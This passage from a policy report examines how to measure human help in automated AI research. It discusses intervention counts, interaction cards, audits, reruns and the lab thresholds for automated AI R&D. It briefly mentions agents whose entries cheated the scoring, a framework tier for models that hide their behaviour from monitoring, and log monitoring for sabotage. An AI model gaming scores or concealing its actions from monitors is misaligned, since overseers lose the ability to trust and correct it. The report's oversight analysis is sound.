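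The approvals and rescues added nothing to the content of the research. The hints took by far the least time of the three inputs that did, but they may have mattered most. The log doesn't show how much they mattered, though reruns with and without them could. If the agents succeed in 70% of reruns with the hints and 10% without them, the run depended heavily on 45 minutes of advice. If they succeed in 70% either way, the advice was unnecessary.

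### Counting interventions and minutes

The number of interventions is easy to report, but it depends on what the company counts. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that spent several weeks studying copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts to make methanol. The agents made 13,679 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and people intervened 16 times, or once per 855 calls, which sounds like very little help.

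Fei and colleagues also sorted the interventions by role, which is more informative than the total. One was the original task, which would not count as an intervention in this report because it came before the run. People also made three technical corrections, set one rule for discarding implausible results, and changed the research goal twice.

The other nine were approvals or answers to questions that the system had referred to a person. In one, someone chose which of the agents' proposals to pursue. In another, someone moved computing power from a less important calculation to a new series of experiments, which then overturned the central claim of the draft paper. An auditing agent had asked for those experiments, so the person may simply have agreed. But choosing them over other work may have required a good understanding of the problem. A count of "approvals" does not distinguish these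 possibilities.

Fei and colleagues separate one-time help from help that every run needs. People turned four of the 16 interventions into reusable instructions, and the same problems did not come back. If those instructions also work in later projects, people would need to repeat only the other 12 interventions. However, the evidence comes from a single project, so it does not show how many new technical problems would arise in the next one.

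Human minutes per agent-hour is a better measure of whether a fixed staff could support more agents, but it still misses much of the effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would track how researchers divide their time, but notes that it could not measure mental effort or easily capture thinking outside the office. For example, a researcher might write a hint in 15 minutes after thinking about the problem all weekend.

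The number of agent-hours can also distort the result. If the example run had lasted ten times as long, and the agents had needed help at the same rate with no extra time for specification or selection, the total would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.15 minutes per agent-hour. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) warns that recorded durations include interruptions and waiting. If all ten agents had waited an hour for each of the nine approvals, 90 of the 1,200 agent-hours would have been idle time, and the slow replies would have made the agents look more independent. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday could be distorted in similar ways.

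### Uninterrupted time, decisions and reruns

The longest stretch without an intervention depends heavily on when the interventions happen. If the 18 interventions in the example were evenly spaced, the longest stretch would be about six hours. If they all came at the start, it would be about 118 hours. An early hint might have made a long stretch possible, or it might only mean that nobody was checking. A company with many runs can also report the longest stretch from any of them, which is weak evidence about a typical run.

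When a run uses several agents, it is unclear whose uninterrupted time to count. If a researcher gives a hint to one of ten agents, the other nine have still worked without interruption. But if the agents share their notes, the hint may reach all of them within minutes.

A company could instead report the share of decisions that people made in each phase of research. Agents4Science, the conference for papers written mainly by AI, asked for something similar. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that each team rated four stages of its work: developing hypotheses, designing and carrying out experiments, analyzing data, and writing. The ratings had four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. Teams rated 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions as at least 95% AI in every stage. People contributed more to the hypotheses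 and experimental design than to the analysis and writing, a difference that a single figure for the whole paper would not have shown.

The teams made these estimates themselves, and they may have wanted to report a large AI share because the conference required AI to be the main author. Researchers inside a company may have the opposite incentive. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

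Percentages of decisions are also hard to interpret. Agents may choose thousands of file names and settings while a person makes a single decision to work on training cost. Counting every decision equally would give the person almost no share, and weighting decisions by importance would require somebody to judge how important each one was. Chan and colleagues suggest asking more specific questions about each major decision, such as whether AI generated the options people chose from, made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed their minds. The answers would still be subjective, but they would make it easier to see what people had done.

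Repeating the run without help is the only one of these measures that tests whether the interventions were necessary. The result applies only to the model, task and budget tested. The repeated run also uses the same specification, and people may again spend three hours choosing the best result. For a broader comparison, Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams, with the form of human help fixed in advance. The gap between AI alone and mixed teams would depend on how skilled the people were, so a company could make its agents look independent by pairing them with weak researchers.

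### Human-AI Interaction Cards

A company can also publish what people and agents contributed and let readers judge. In their paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists the main human and AI contributions in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The table summarizes two of these cards. One is for LeeSeo26, a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo about sets of points in a network in which no two points are neighbors. The other is for BKKKZ26, the paper that grew out of Aletheia's solution to an Erdős problem.

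| Step | LeeSeo26 | BKKKZ26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People | Ask for a proof of an inequality | Ask for a solution to the Erdős problem |
| 2. AI | Deep Think gives a correct proof | Aletheia gives a correct solution |
| 3. People | Ask about a harder extension | Prove a more general result and ask for a further generalization |
| 4. AI | Aletheia outlines a proof, with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas | Deep Think proposes a generalization, with a rough argument |
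| 5. People | Work out the details and find simpler proofs | Generalize it further, prove it rigorously and find examples showing that it is the best possible |

Feng and colleagues rate both papers as collaborations, but the cards show two different kinds. Lee and Seo received the overall strategy from Aletheia and supplied the details, while in BKKKZ26 the mathematicians helped decide what the theorem should be. A reader can see this difference in five lines, but could not learn it from a count of messages or minutes.

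The cards leave out some of the selection among models' answers. The LeeSeo26 card lists only Aletheia's answer to the harder extension, and Feng and colleagues mention the other models' less useful answers only in a footnote. The card also attributes the first proof to Gemini 3 Deep Think, while the main text attributes it to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so even a five-line card needs checking against the logs.

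A neat card can also make an exchange look easier to repeat than it was. When Feng and colleagues tried the prompts from these papers on another agent, they found the BKKKZ26 interaction "too messy to replicate exactly". Anyone testing whether the mathematicians' guidance was necessary would have to start from the raw exchange.

These problems get worse as runs get longer. A card could list all 18 interventions in the example log, but not everything ten agents did in 120 hours, so somebody would have to choose which agent actions to include. If the card left out what the agents had done before a hint, a reader could not tell whether the hint gave them a new idea or repeated one they already had. Feng and colleagues accept that their template will not suit every collaboration. As a minimum, they suggest publishing the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the AI's essential new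 insights. To support a claim about autonomy, a company would also have to publish the essential insights that came from people.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a report that might work better for long runs. It includes the number of messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. It also includes the number of times people corrected the AI and the number of times the AI corrected people. It then lists the turning points, with the decisive words quoted and the contributions of the person and the AI described for each. In the example, the three hints would probably qualify as turning points, and most of the approvals would not.

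Eigner and colleagues refuse to calculate an overall AI share because they see no common unit for a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and the final decision to accept a result. They also ask the company to state its counting rule and give two counts when a case is borderline. If one of the three hints might have been only a clarification, the company would report "two or three hints". The method is weaker when a company reports on itself, because the people who commission the report also choose how private it should be and could keep their own ideas out of it. Eigner and colleagues tried the checking part of their framework on a small mathematical example but did not produce this report for it, so the example does not show how well the method handles a long run.

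### What developers disclose

The survey by Ding and colleagues, whose five axes of autonomy include accountability, also measured what developers disclose. They examined the papers and public materials for 24 working research systems, most of them for AI and machine learning:

- 83% had released their code.
- 38% had released the random seeds or the execution traces, which record what a system did.
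- 67% disclosed how they selected results.
- 88% disclosed at least one point at which people contributed.

Outsiders can therefore usually inspect the code but often can't reconstruct what happened when it ran. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code worked, so the share of runs that someone could repeat may be even lower.

The 88% figure counts the 21 of 24 systems whose developers disclosed a human entry point, such as a topic, a template, a baseline or approval at each step. The other three run without further help once somebody starts them, and two of those only review papers. Because the figure depends on disclosure, a system whose developer hid human help could also end up in that group. The figure does not measure how much people contributed, since a system that needs only a topic counts the same as one that needs approval at every step. According to the survey's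 full table, nine of the 24 systems involved people at each step.

The 67% figure for selection is less certain than the figure for code because the survey's two coders agreed on selection for only 60% of the systems they both labeled.

Ding and colleagues also offer a checklist for reviewers. Five of its eight items bear on human input:

| What developers should disclose | Minimum evidence | Systems that already do |
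|---|---|---|
| Where people enter the process | A list of the entry points | 88% |
| Attempts and selection | The number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Seeds or traces | A record that allows a rerun | 38% |
| Where the baseline came from | Its source and how much effort went into tuning it | Not measured |
| Hypotheses chosen in advance | A registration with a date and time | Not measured |

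The checklist requires developers to provide the seed and a record of the prompts, tool calls, models and outputs; a screenshot or a selected transcript is not enough. Its standard for human entry points is much weaker. The company in the example could meet it by writing "specification, approvals, rescues, hints and final selection" without saying what the hints were. For claims about autonomy, the checklist should also require the wording, time and purpose of every intervention.

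### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor checking a claim of autonomy needs complete logs, a count of all runs, rules fixed beforehand and an independent rerun.

Complete logs have to cover people as well as agents. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, recommends logging everything and includes an instruction for agents never to delete, overwrite or summarize earlier session logs. Agents may still describe their own decisions inaccurately, so the software should also record every command and message automatically.

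Conversations between people are harder to capture. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* points out that a spoken veto leaves no record unless someone writes it down. MatHarness limits this problem by requiring people to act through recorded messages and decisions and forbidding direct file edits. A company could adopt the same rule and let the auditor interview staff about anything that happened outside the system.

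Somebody then has to analyze the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) notes that there is still no standard method and proposes one based on current practice. An auditor could use an AI classifier to find interventions, as OpenAI did, but should read a random sample of the sessions in which it found none, because a short hint is easy to mistake for an ordinary instruction.

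The auditor can check the number of runs against the company's computing records. If the company reports one run of 1,200 agent-hours, but its records show 30,000 agent-hours on the same task, it may have done 25 runs of that size. The company might have a good explanation, such as early tests of the scaffolding, but it would have to provide one. This check takes little effort compared with repeating the research, and it is hard to evade because even a failed run uses computing power.

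The rules should define what counts as a run, a success, a hint and an approval. Otherwise, the company could decide after a success that the most useful hint was only a clarification. Eigner and colleagues freeze the claims before checking begins. Changing a claim later means starting a new run and keeping the old one on record. An auditor could treat a task specification the same way, and have two people classify the interventions separately before comparing their answers.

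For the rerun, the auditor should control the only channel through which people can reach the agents. In the example, the auditor could first grant every approval automatically and withhold the rescues and hints. If the agents still succeed, they did not need that help on this task. If they fail, the auditor could restore the rescues but not the hints, and repeat each version enough times to tell a real difference from luck. To test the other human inputs, the auditor could give the agents a new task written outside the company and accept whichever result the agents themselves rank first.

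Companies may have good reasons not to publish all of this, since their hints and task specifications could reveal what they plan to build next. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with selected groups, such as outside auditors or government officials. A company could then publish the number of runs, the time people spent on each kind of input and the results of the reruns, and an auditor could check these figures against the confidential logs.

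The company-wide averages that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish are useful for following trends, but they can't show how much people helped with a particular run that a company presents as a breakthrough.

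## Thresholds for automated AI research and the human help they allow

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for automated AI research, but they differ widely in how much human help they allow. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold, although Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that the company had measured. Under other wordings, a system might never meet the threshold as long as a person still clicked "approve".

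### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. It gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research:

- Substitution: Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
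- Acceleration: AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference.

The substitution test is about what the models could do, so AI could pass even if the researchers are still employed. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do the same work for $5 billion would pass. But the test covers only two kinds of employee, so if executives choose the research priorities, AI might pass without being able to choose them.

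Anthropic illustrates the acceleration test with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would contain two such years of progress, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. A doubling of the pace of progress that came mainly from more staff or more chips would not count either.

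The acceleration test allows far more human help than the substitution test. Progress can double while people still do up to half of the original work, according to the formula for leftover human work.

Anthropic says it has met the acceleration threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces this change in the company's investor prospectus. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's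 research is heading.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data but could not settle the matter either. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at about 2, which is also the company's threshold.

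### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Because it likens the model to an assistant, this threshold assumes that people are still in charge. OpenAI must tighten its security when a model reaches High.

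A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is several months of producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. At that rate, an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

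The two indicators allow different amounts of human help. A superhuman research scientist would presumably not need an expert's hints. But research could speed up fivefold while people still did up to a fifth of the original work, so OpenAI might have to declare its research fully automated while its staff still made the most important decisions.

OpenAI's thresholds for other dangers refer to human involvement more directly. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached this level, and described the ability as working "without a person guiding each step". If OpenAI applied both phrases to automated research, a run in which a person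 sends one hint a day would count as "without a person guiding each step" but not as "without human intervention".

The thresholds may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was already rewriting it. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2025 wording still applies.

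The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The lower one applies when AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, but the framework gives no number for "substantially". The higher one applies when AI can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. If "any team" means every team, this is close to Anthropic's substitution test, but with a stricter limit on cost. If one team is enough, AI could reach the level much earlier by replacing a team whose work is easy to specify and score.

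### From research intern to automated researcher

OpenAI's research goals, which are separate from its safety thresholds, refer to people more explicitly. The "research intern" it announced in September works "under human direction" on well-defined tasks. Jungco compares it to a layer of workers around the human researchers, who decide what needs doing and assign it limited pieces of the work.

By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision". A supervisor may only check the work and stop it if necessary, without choosing the research question as a person directing the run would. Kahn describes the planned system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. AI would then take over most of the "Decide" phase in Epoch AI's list.

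Neither definition requires the system to work without people. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* sets a goal of finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop". A system that fits the definition of the automated researcher might need its supervisors, or it might have them only because OpenAI wants them there. If it did not need them, OpenAI's research could be self-sustaining in the strict sense, and the company could still truthfully describe every run as supervised.

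### Laws and international proposals

Governments have so far left most of the details to companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both have companies describe how they assess severe risks. Neither sets a threshold for automated AI research, so each company has to set its own.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both, treats self-improvement as one way people might lose control of a model. In its highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods, and can hide its behavior from monitoring. An AI that ran all of OpenAI's research openly and obediently would not fit this description. The framework applies mainly to released models and covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks from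 evading oversight. But automated AI research takes place inside the company and may use unreleased models.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The definition is not about research, but the word "meaningful" would be useful in a research milestone, because a person who approves every request without reading it is probably not providing meaningful oversight.

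A group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a stricter limit in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They stated that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This could rule out any system that can do without one of the two, or only systems that need neither. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrote their own tools for 80 cycles, had its developers' permission but little help from them once it was running. It had therefore exceeded the limit by 2025 on the first reading, but the second allows any system that still needs human approval, even if that takes only a click.

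On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering, among other things, human oversight and independent checks. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI development involves little or no human input. This is not yet a usable milestone, because an inspector would need to know how much input is "little" and which kinds count.

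### Four ways to word a milestone

Suppose a government wants companies to report when agents make a substantial advance on an open problem in AI research. It could allow for human help in four ways:

| Wording | What a company would have to report |
|---|---|
| No interventions | An advance from a run in which nobody intervened |
| Fixed budget | An advance from a run that took at most one minute of human time per agent-hour |
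| Substitution | An advance from a run in which AI, or a person without expertise, could have supplied every human input |
| Outcome only | A doubling of the company's rate of progress, plausibly because of automation, however much people helped |

Two cases are good tests of these wordings, assuming that both results count as substantial advances. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents worked for 800 hours on a problem that people had specified in detail. In the invented run, ten agents looked for a cheaper training method and received nine approvals, six technical rescues and three hints.

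| Wording | Does the weak-to-strong experiment trigger it? | Does the run with 18 interventions trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| No interventions | Yes, unless repairs to the scoring count as interventions | No, and the nine approvals alone would prevent it |
| Fixed budget | Probably not, if the budget has to cover the setup | Yes, at 0.55 minutes per agent-hour, but no if the company also counts the scaffolding |
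| Substitution | Not on present evidence | Only if tests show that experts were unnecessary |
| Outcome only | No | No |

#### No interventions

A threshold that allowed no human interventions would have given the earliest warning in the Anthropic case. The company published the experiment in April, about seven months before it declared that it had reached its own threshold. But the warning would have been partly false, because people had chosen the problem, written the scoring rules and disqualified the entries that cheated. Small experiments with automatic scores would also meet such a threshold very often, since Karpathy's autoresearch loop and many of its imitations can run all night without an intervention.

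This wording can also miss a capable system. If reruns of the invented run succeeded just as often without the hints and rescues, the company would still have nothing to report, even though the agents needed only permission from people during the run.

#### A fixed budget

A budget for human time is easier to apply consistently, and a regulator can choose how early the warning comes by setting the budget higher or lower. At one minute of human time per agent-hour, 100 researchers could in principle keep 6,000 agents running. The budget therefore measures something close to self-sustaining research in the weak sense.

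A limit of one minute of human work per agent-hour would allow about 13 hours for the weak-to-strong experiment. That is unlikely to be enough to prepare three datasets, tune four baselines and build a scoring service. If the limit covered only interventions, the experiment would probably qualify.

A budget's main weakness is that every minute counts the same. The three hints in the invented run would fit easily within the budget even if the agents could hardly have succeeded without them. The run would then count as nearly independent under the milestone, although it depended on an expert. A company could also stay over the budget by having staff spend hours on unnecessary reviews, or get under it by letting idle agents add to the total.

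#### Substitution

The substitution wording comes closest to testing whether research could continue without its human researchers. Approvals do not matter under it, because a program could grant them. It can also serve as a warning while the company still employs all its researchers, because it depends on what AI could do rather than who currently does the work.

The weak-to-strong experiment would not have met the threshold in April. Ideas that Claude wrote in advance had not helped the agents in early trials, and nobody tested whether Claude could have written or repaired the scoring rules. For the invented run, the company would have to repeat the work with substitutes for the hints, the task specification and the selection of results.

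This wording should produce the fewest false alarms, but it is also the most expensive to apply, since a long run may have to be repeated dozens of times. A company that runs no tests will never find that AI could have replaced its experts. The government would therefore have to require the tests, or treat an input as replaceable until the company showed otherwise.

It also matters whether a threshold allows help from a non-expert or only from AI. If a non-expert can supply everything the agents need, the company no longer depends on scarce talent and can expand quickly by hiring. But it still depends on people, so a threshold that allows non-expert help is better suited to giving early warning than to showing that research can sustain itself without people.

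#### Outcome only

A government that measures only the rate of progress does not have to inspect logs or decide what counts as a hint. It is also not misled by a run that looks impressive but contributes nothing to later research. Neither example would meet this threshold, because a single advance does not double a company's rate of progress. The Anthropic result fell especially far short, since a related method made no measurable difference to the company's own model.

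A milestone based only on outcomes tends to come late, because a speedup has to affect several models before anyone can measure it reliably, unless the company acts on what it expects, as Anthropic did in November. It can also cause false alarms. An important human idea or a large purchase of chips can look like the effect of automation, which is why Anthropic's policy takes the cause into account. Such a milestone would also miss agents that could replace the researchers but that the company had not yet allowed to do so.

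### Incentives to overstate and understate autonomy

A company that wants to impress investors or recruits has reason to make its agents look independent. Under a ban on interventions, it could do this without lying, for example by writing the three hints from the invented run into the task specification and starting again. If the agents then succeeded, the company could report a run with no interventions, although the same people had supplied the same ideas. An auditor would notice only by looking at the earlier runs.

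Companies also have reasons to understate what their agents can do, because reaching a threshold can restrict development or bring other obligations. OpenAI would have to halt development at Critical. Anthropic's commitments are milder. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, such as better security. It must also obtain an outside review if it significantly redacts its risk report. It has promised that if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

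Token human approvals could help a company avoid such obligations. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If a person had to click "approve" once a day, the company could argue that the research was not fully autonomous, even if that person had never refused. The policy partly limits this loophole by also covering internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The definition of a milestone could limit it further by excluding approvals that people grant without changing anything. The nine approvals in the invented run would then not count as human help, but a refusal that stopped the agents from wasting their budget would.

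Companies do sometimes announce that they have reached a threshold. Anthropic's declaration appeared in a document for investors, who would want to know both that the company faced a new risk and that its research was speeding up. Outsiders can't easily tell which incentive was stronger, or whether either affected the decision. OpenAI's declaration about Astra came with clearer disadvantages for the company, since it had already restricted the model and paused many research workloads until they could meet a higher security standard.

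How a company handles uncertainty affects these incentives. In August, OpenAI acted on Astra's cyber capabilities before it had decided that they were Critical, because it could not rule that out. Under this rule, a company gains nothing by leaving a question untested. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to automated research, it would have had to act on its July models unless it could rule out that they had crossed the threshold. METR's later finding suggests that ruling this out would have been difficult.

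### Criticism of late and self-certified thresholds

Critics argue that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late to be useful. By the time a company has a superhuman research-scientist agent, AI can already do research better than the people who are supposed to react. The speedup indicator may not come any earlier. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 speed would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the indicator applied. At the doubled speed in Anthropic's threshold, six months would bring one year's worth. The real figure for OpenAI could be higher, because progress would probably keep accelerating after it reached five times the old speed.

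Both indicators are also hard to measure. OpenAI's framework neither includes a test for a superhuman research scientist nor defines how much improvement counts as a generation. One proposed replacement is to halt development when METR's "time horizon" reaches two months. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher might take to write a paper for a leading conference. Outsiders could check this threshold much more easily. But it measures how well agents do on tasks that people have written and can score, so it would not show whether agents could choose their own.

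OpenAI can reply that it also has a lower threshold, High, whose stated purpose is to make sure that safety research and security are well advanced before a model reaches Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that High was not set too high, because models below it were not frightening in this respect. That is a fair defense of where High is set, but a weaker defense of what it requires, which is better security but not an outside inspection or a slower pace.

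The other common complaint is that companies certify themselves. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on a risk report. Critics of OpenAI's framework also point out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

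Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) similarly complained that OpenAI set the goal for the research intern, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The intern is a research goal, not a safety threshold, so a generous grade does not directly put anyone at risk. But OpenAI will have the same control over the evidence when it decides whether it has reached Critical, and it will then have an incentive to understate its progress.

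Outside scrutiny has increased since then. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR and two other groups would assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This should make problems harder to hide, but assessing whether monitoring works is different from deciding whether a model has reached a self-improvement threshold. METR's review of Anthropic came closer to that decision, because METR gave its own view of the threshold, but Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review and made the official decision itself.

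Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for the companies' frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed thresholds that all leading companies would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they want the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but have not proposed an exact level.

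### How much help an early warning should allow

There is a good case for allowing more human help in an early warning, which might lead to an inspection, than in a finding of full automation, which might lead to a pause, because an inspection is less burdensome. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a dangerous acceleration would do 100 units of harm, that either response would prevent it, and that the burden of an inspection is 2 units and that of a pause is 40. The inspection is then worthwhile if the chance of such an acceleration is above 2%, and the pause if it is above 40%. A run with several expert hints might justify the inspection but not the pause. In practice, an inspection would probably prevent less harm than a pause, but the threshold for the less burdensome response should still be much lower.

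Preparation also takes time. At its threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects and to keep logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage. These measures take longer than a week to put in place, so if the threshold is met only when agents need no human help, the company will have to work on them while its research is moving fastest. The remaining human steps may also disappear suddenly, as when a company stops requiring a review that its agents no longer need.

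The main objection to a milestone that allows any amount of human help is that it would trigger warnings too often. The AI Scientist would have met it in 2024, the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025, and autoresearch and the weak-to-strong experiment within two months of each other in 2026. Officials who had investigated all four and found no danger might not look closely at a fifth.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. In March 2025, it split its existing thresholds for AI research into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level work. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic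 had already noted the same difficulty with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, so the lower threshold gave more than nine months' notice before the company declared in November that it had reached its current one. But the lower threshold was also hard to act on, because the company could neither confirm nor rule out that a model had reached it. In the current policy, Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses.

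A government could reduce the number of alarms by having several levels and responding to each company only when it first reaches a new one:

| Human help that the research may include | Response |
|---|---|
| A detailed task, hints, human selection of results, and up to six minutes of human time per agent-hour | The company reports all human input and the number of attempts |
| A broad aim, approvals and technical rescues, but no hints; agents select the results | Outside inspectors repeat some runs without the remaining help |
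| A broad aim and approvals only, for several research cycles in a row | The company pauses until outsiders have accepted its safeguards |

Each level would also need a standard for the research itself, such as an improvement that holds up on one of the company's large models. Otherwise, an overnight run on a toy model could reach the top level. To catch companies that keep unnecessary staff involved, inspectors could also test runs with the human help removed or replaced by agents. If the invented run succeeded as often without its hints, and agents could select the results as well as people did, the company would move to the second level even if its researchers kept giving advice.

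The top level still allows a person to state the aim, since somebody always has to start the research. That aim should be broad, such as "make our next model cheaper to train", rather than a forty-page plan. Inspectors would have to read the specification to judge whether it is broad enough. If they were unsure, they could replace it with one sentence and run the agents again.
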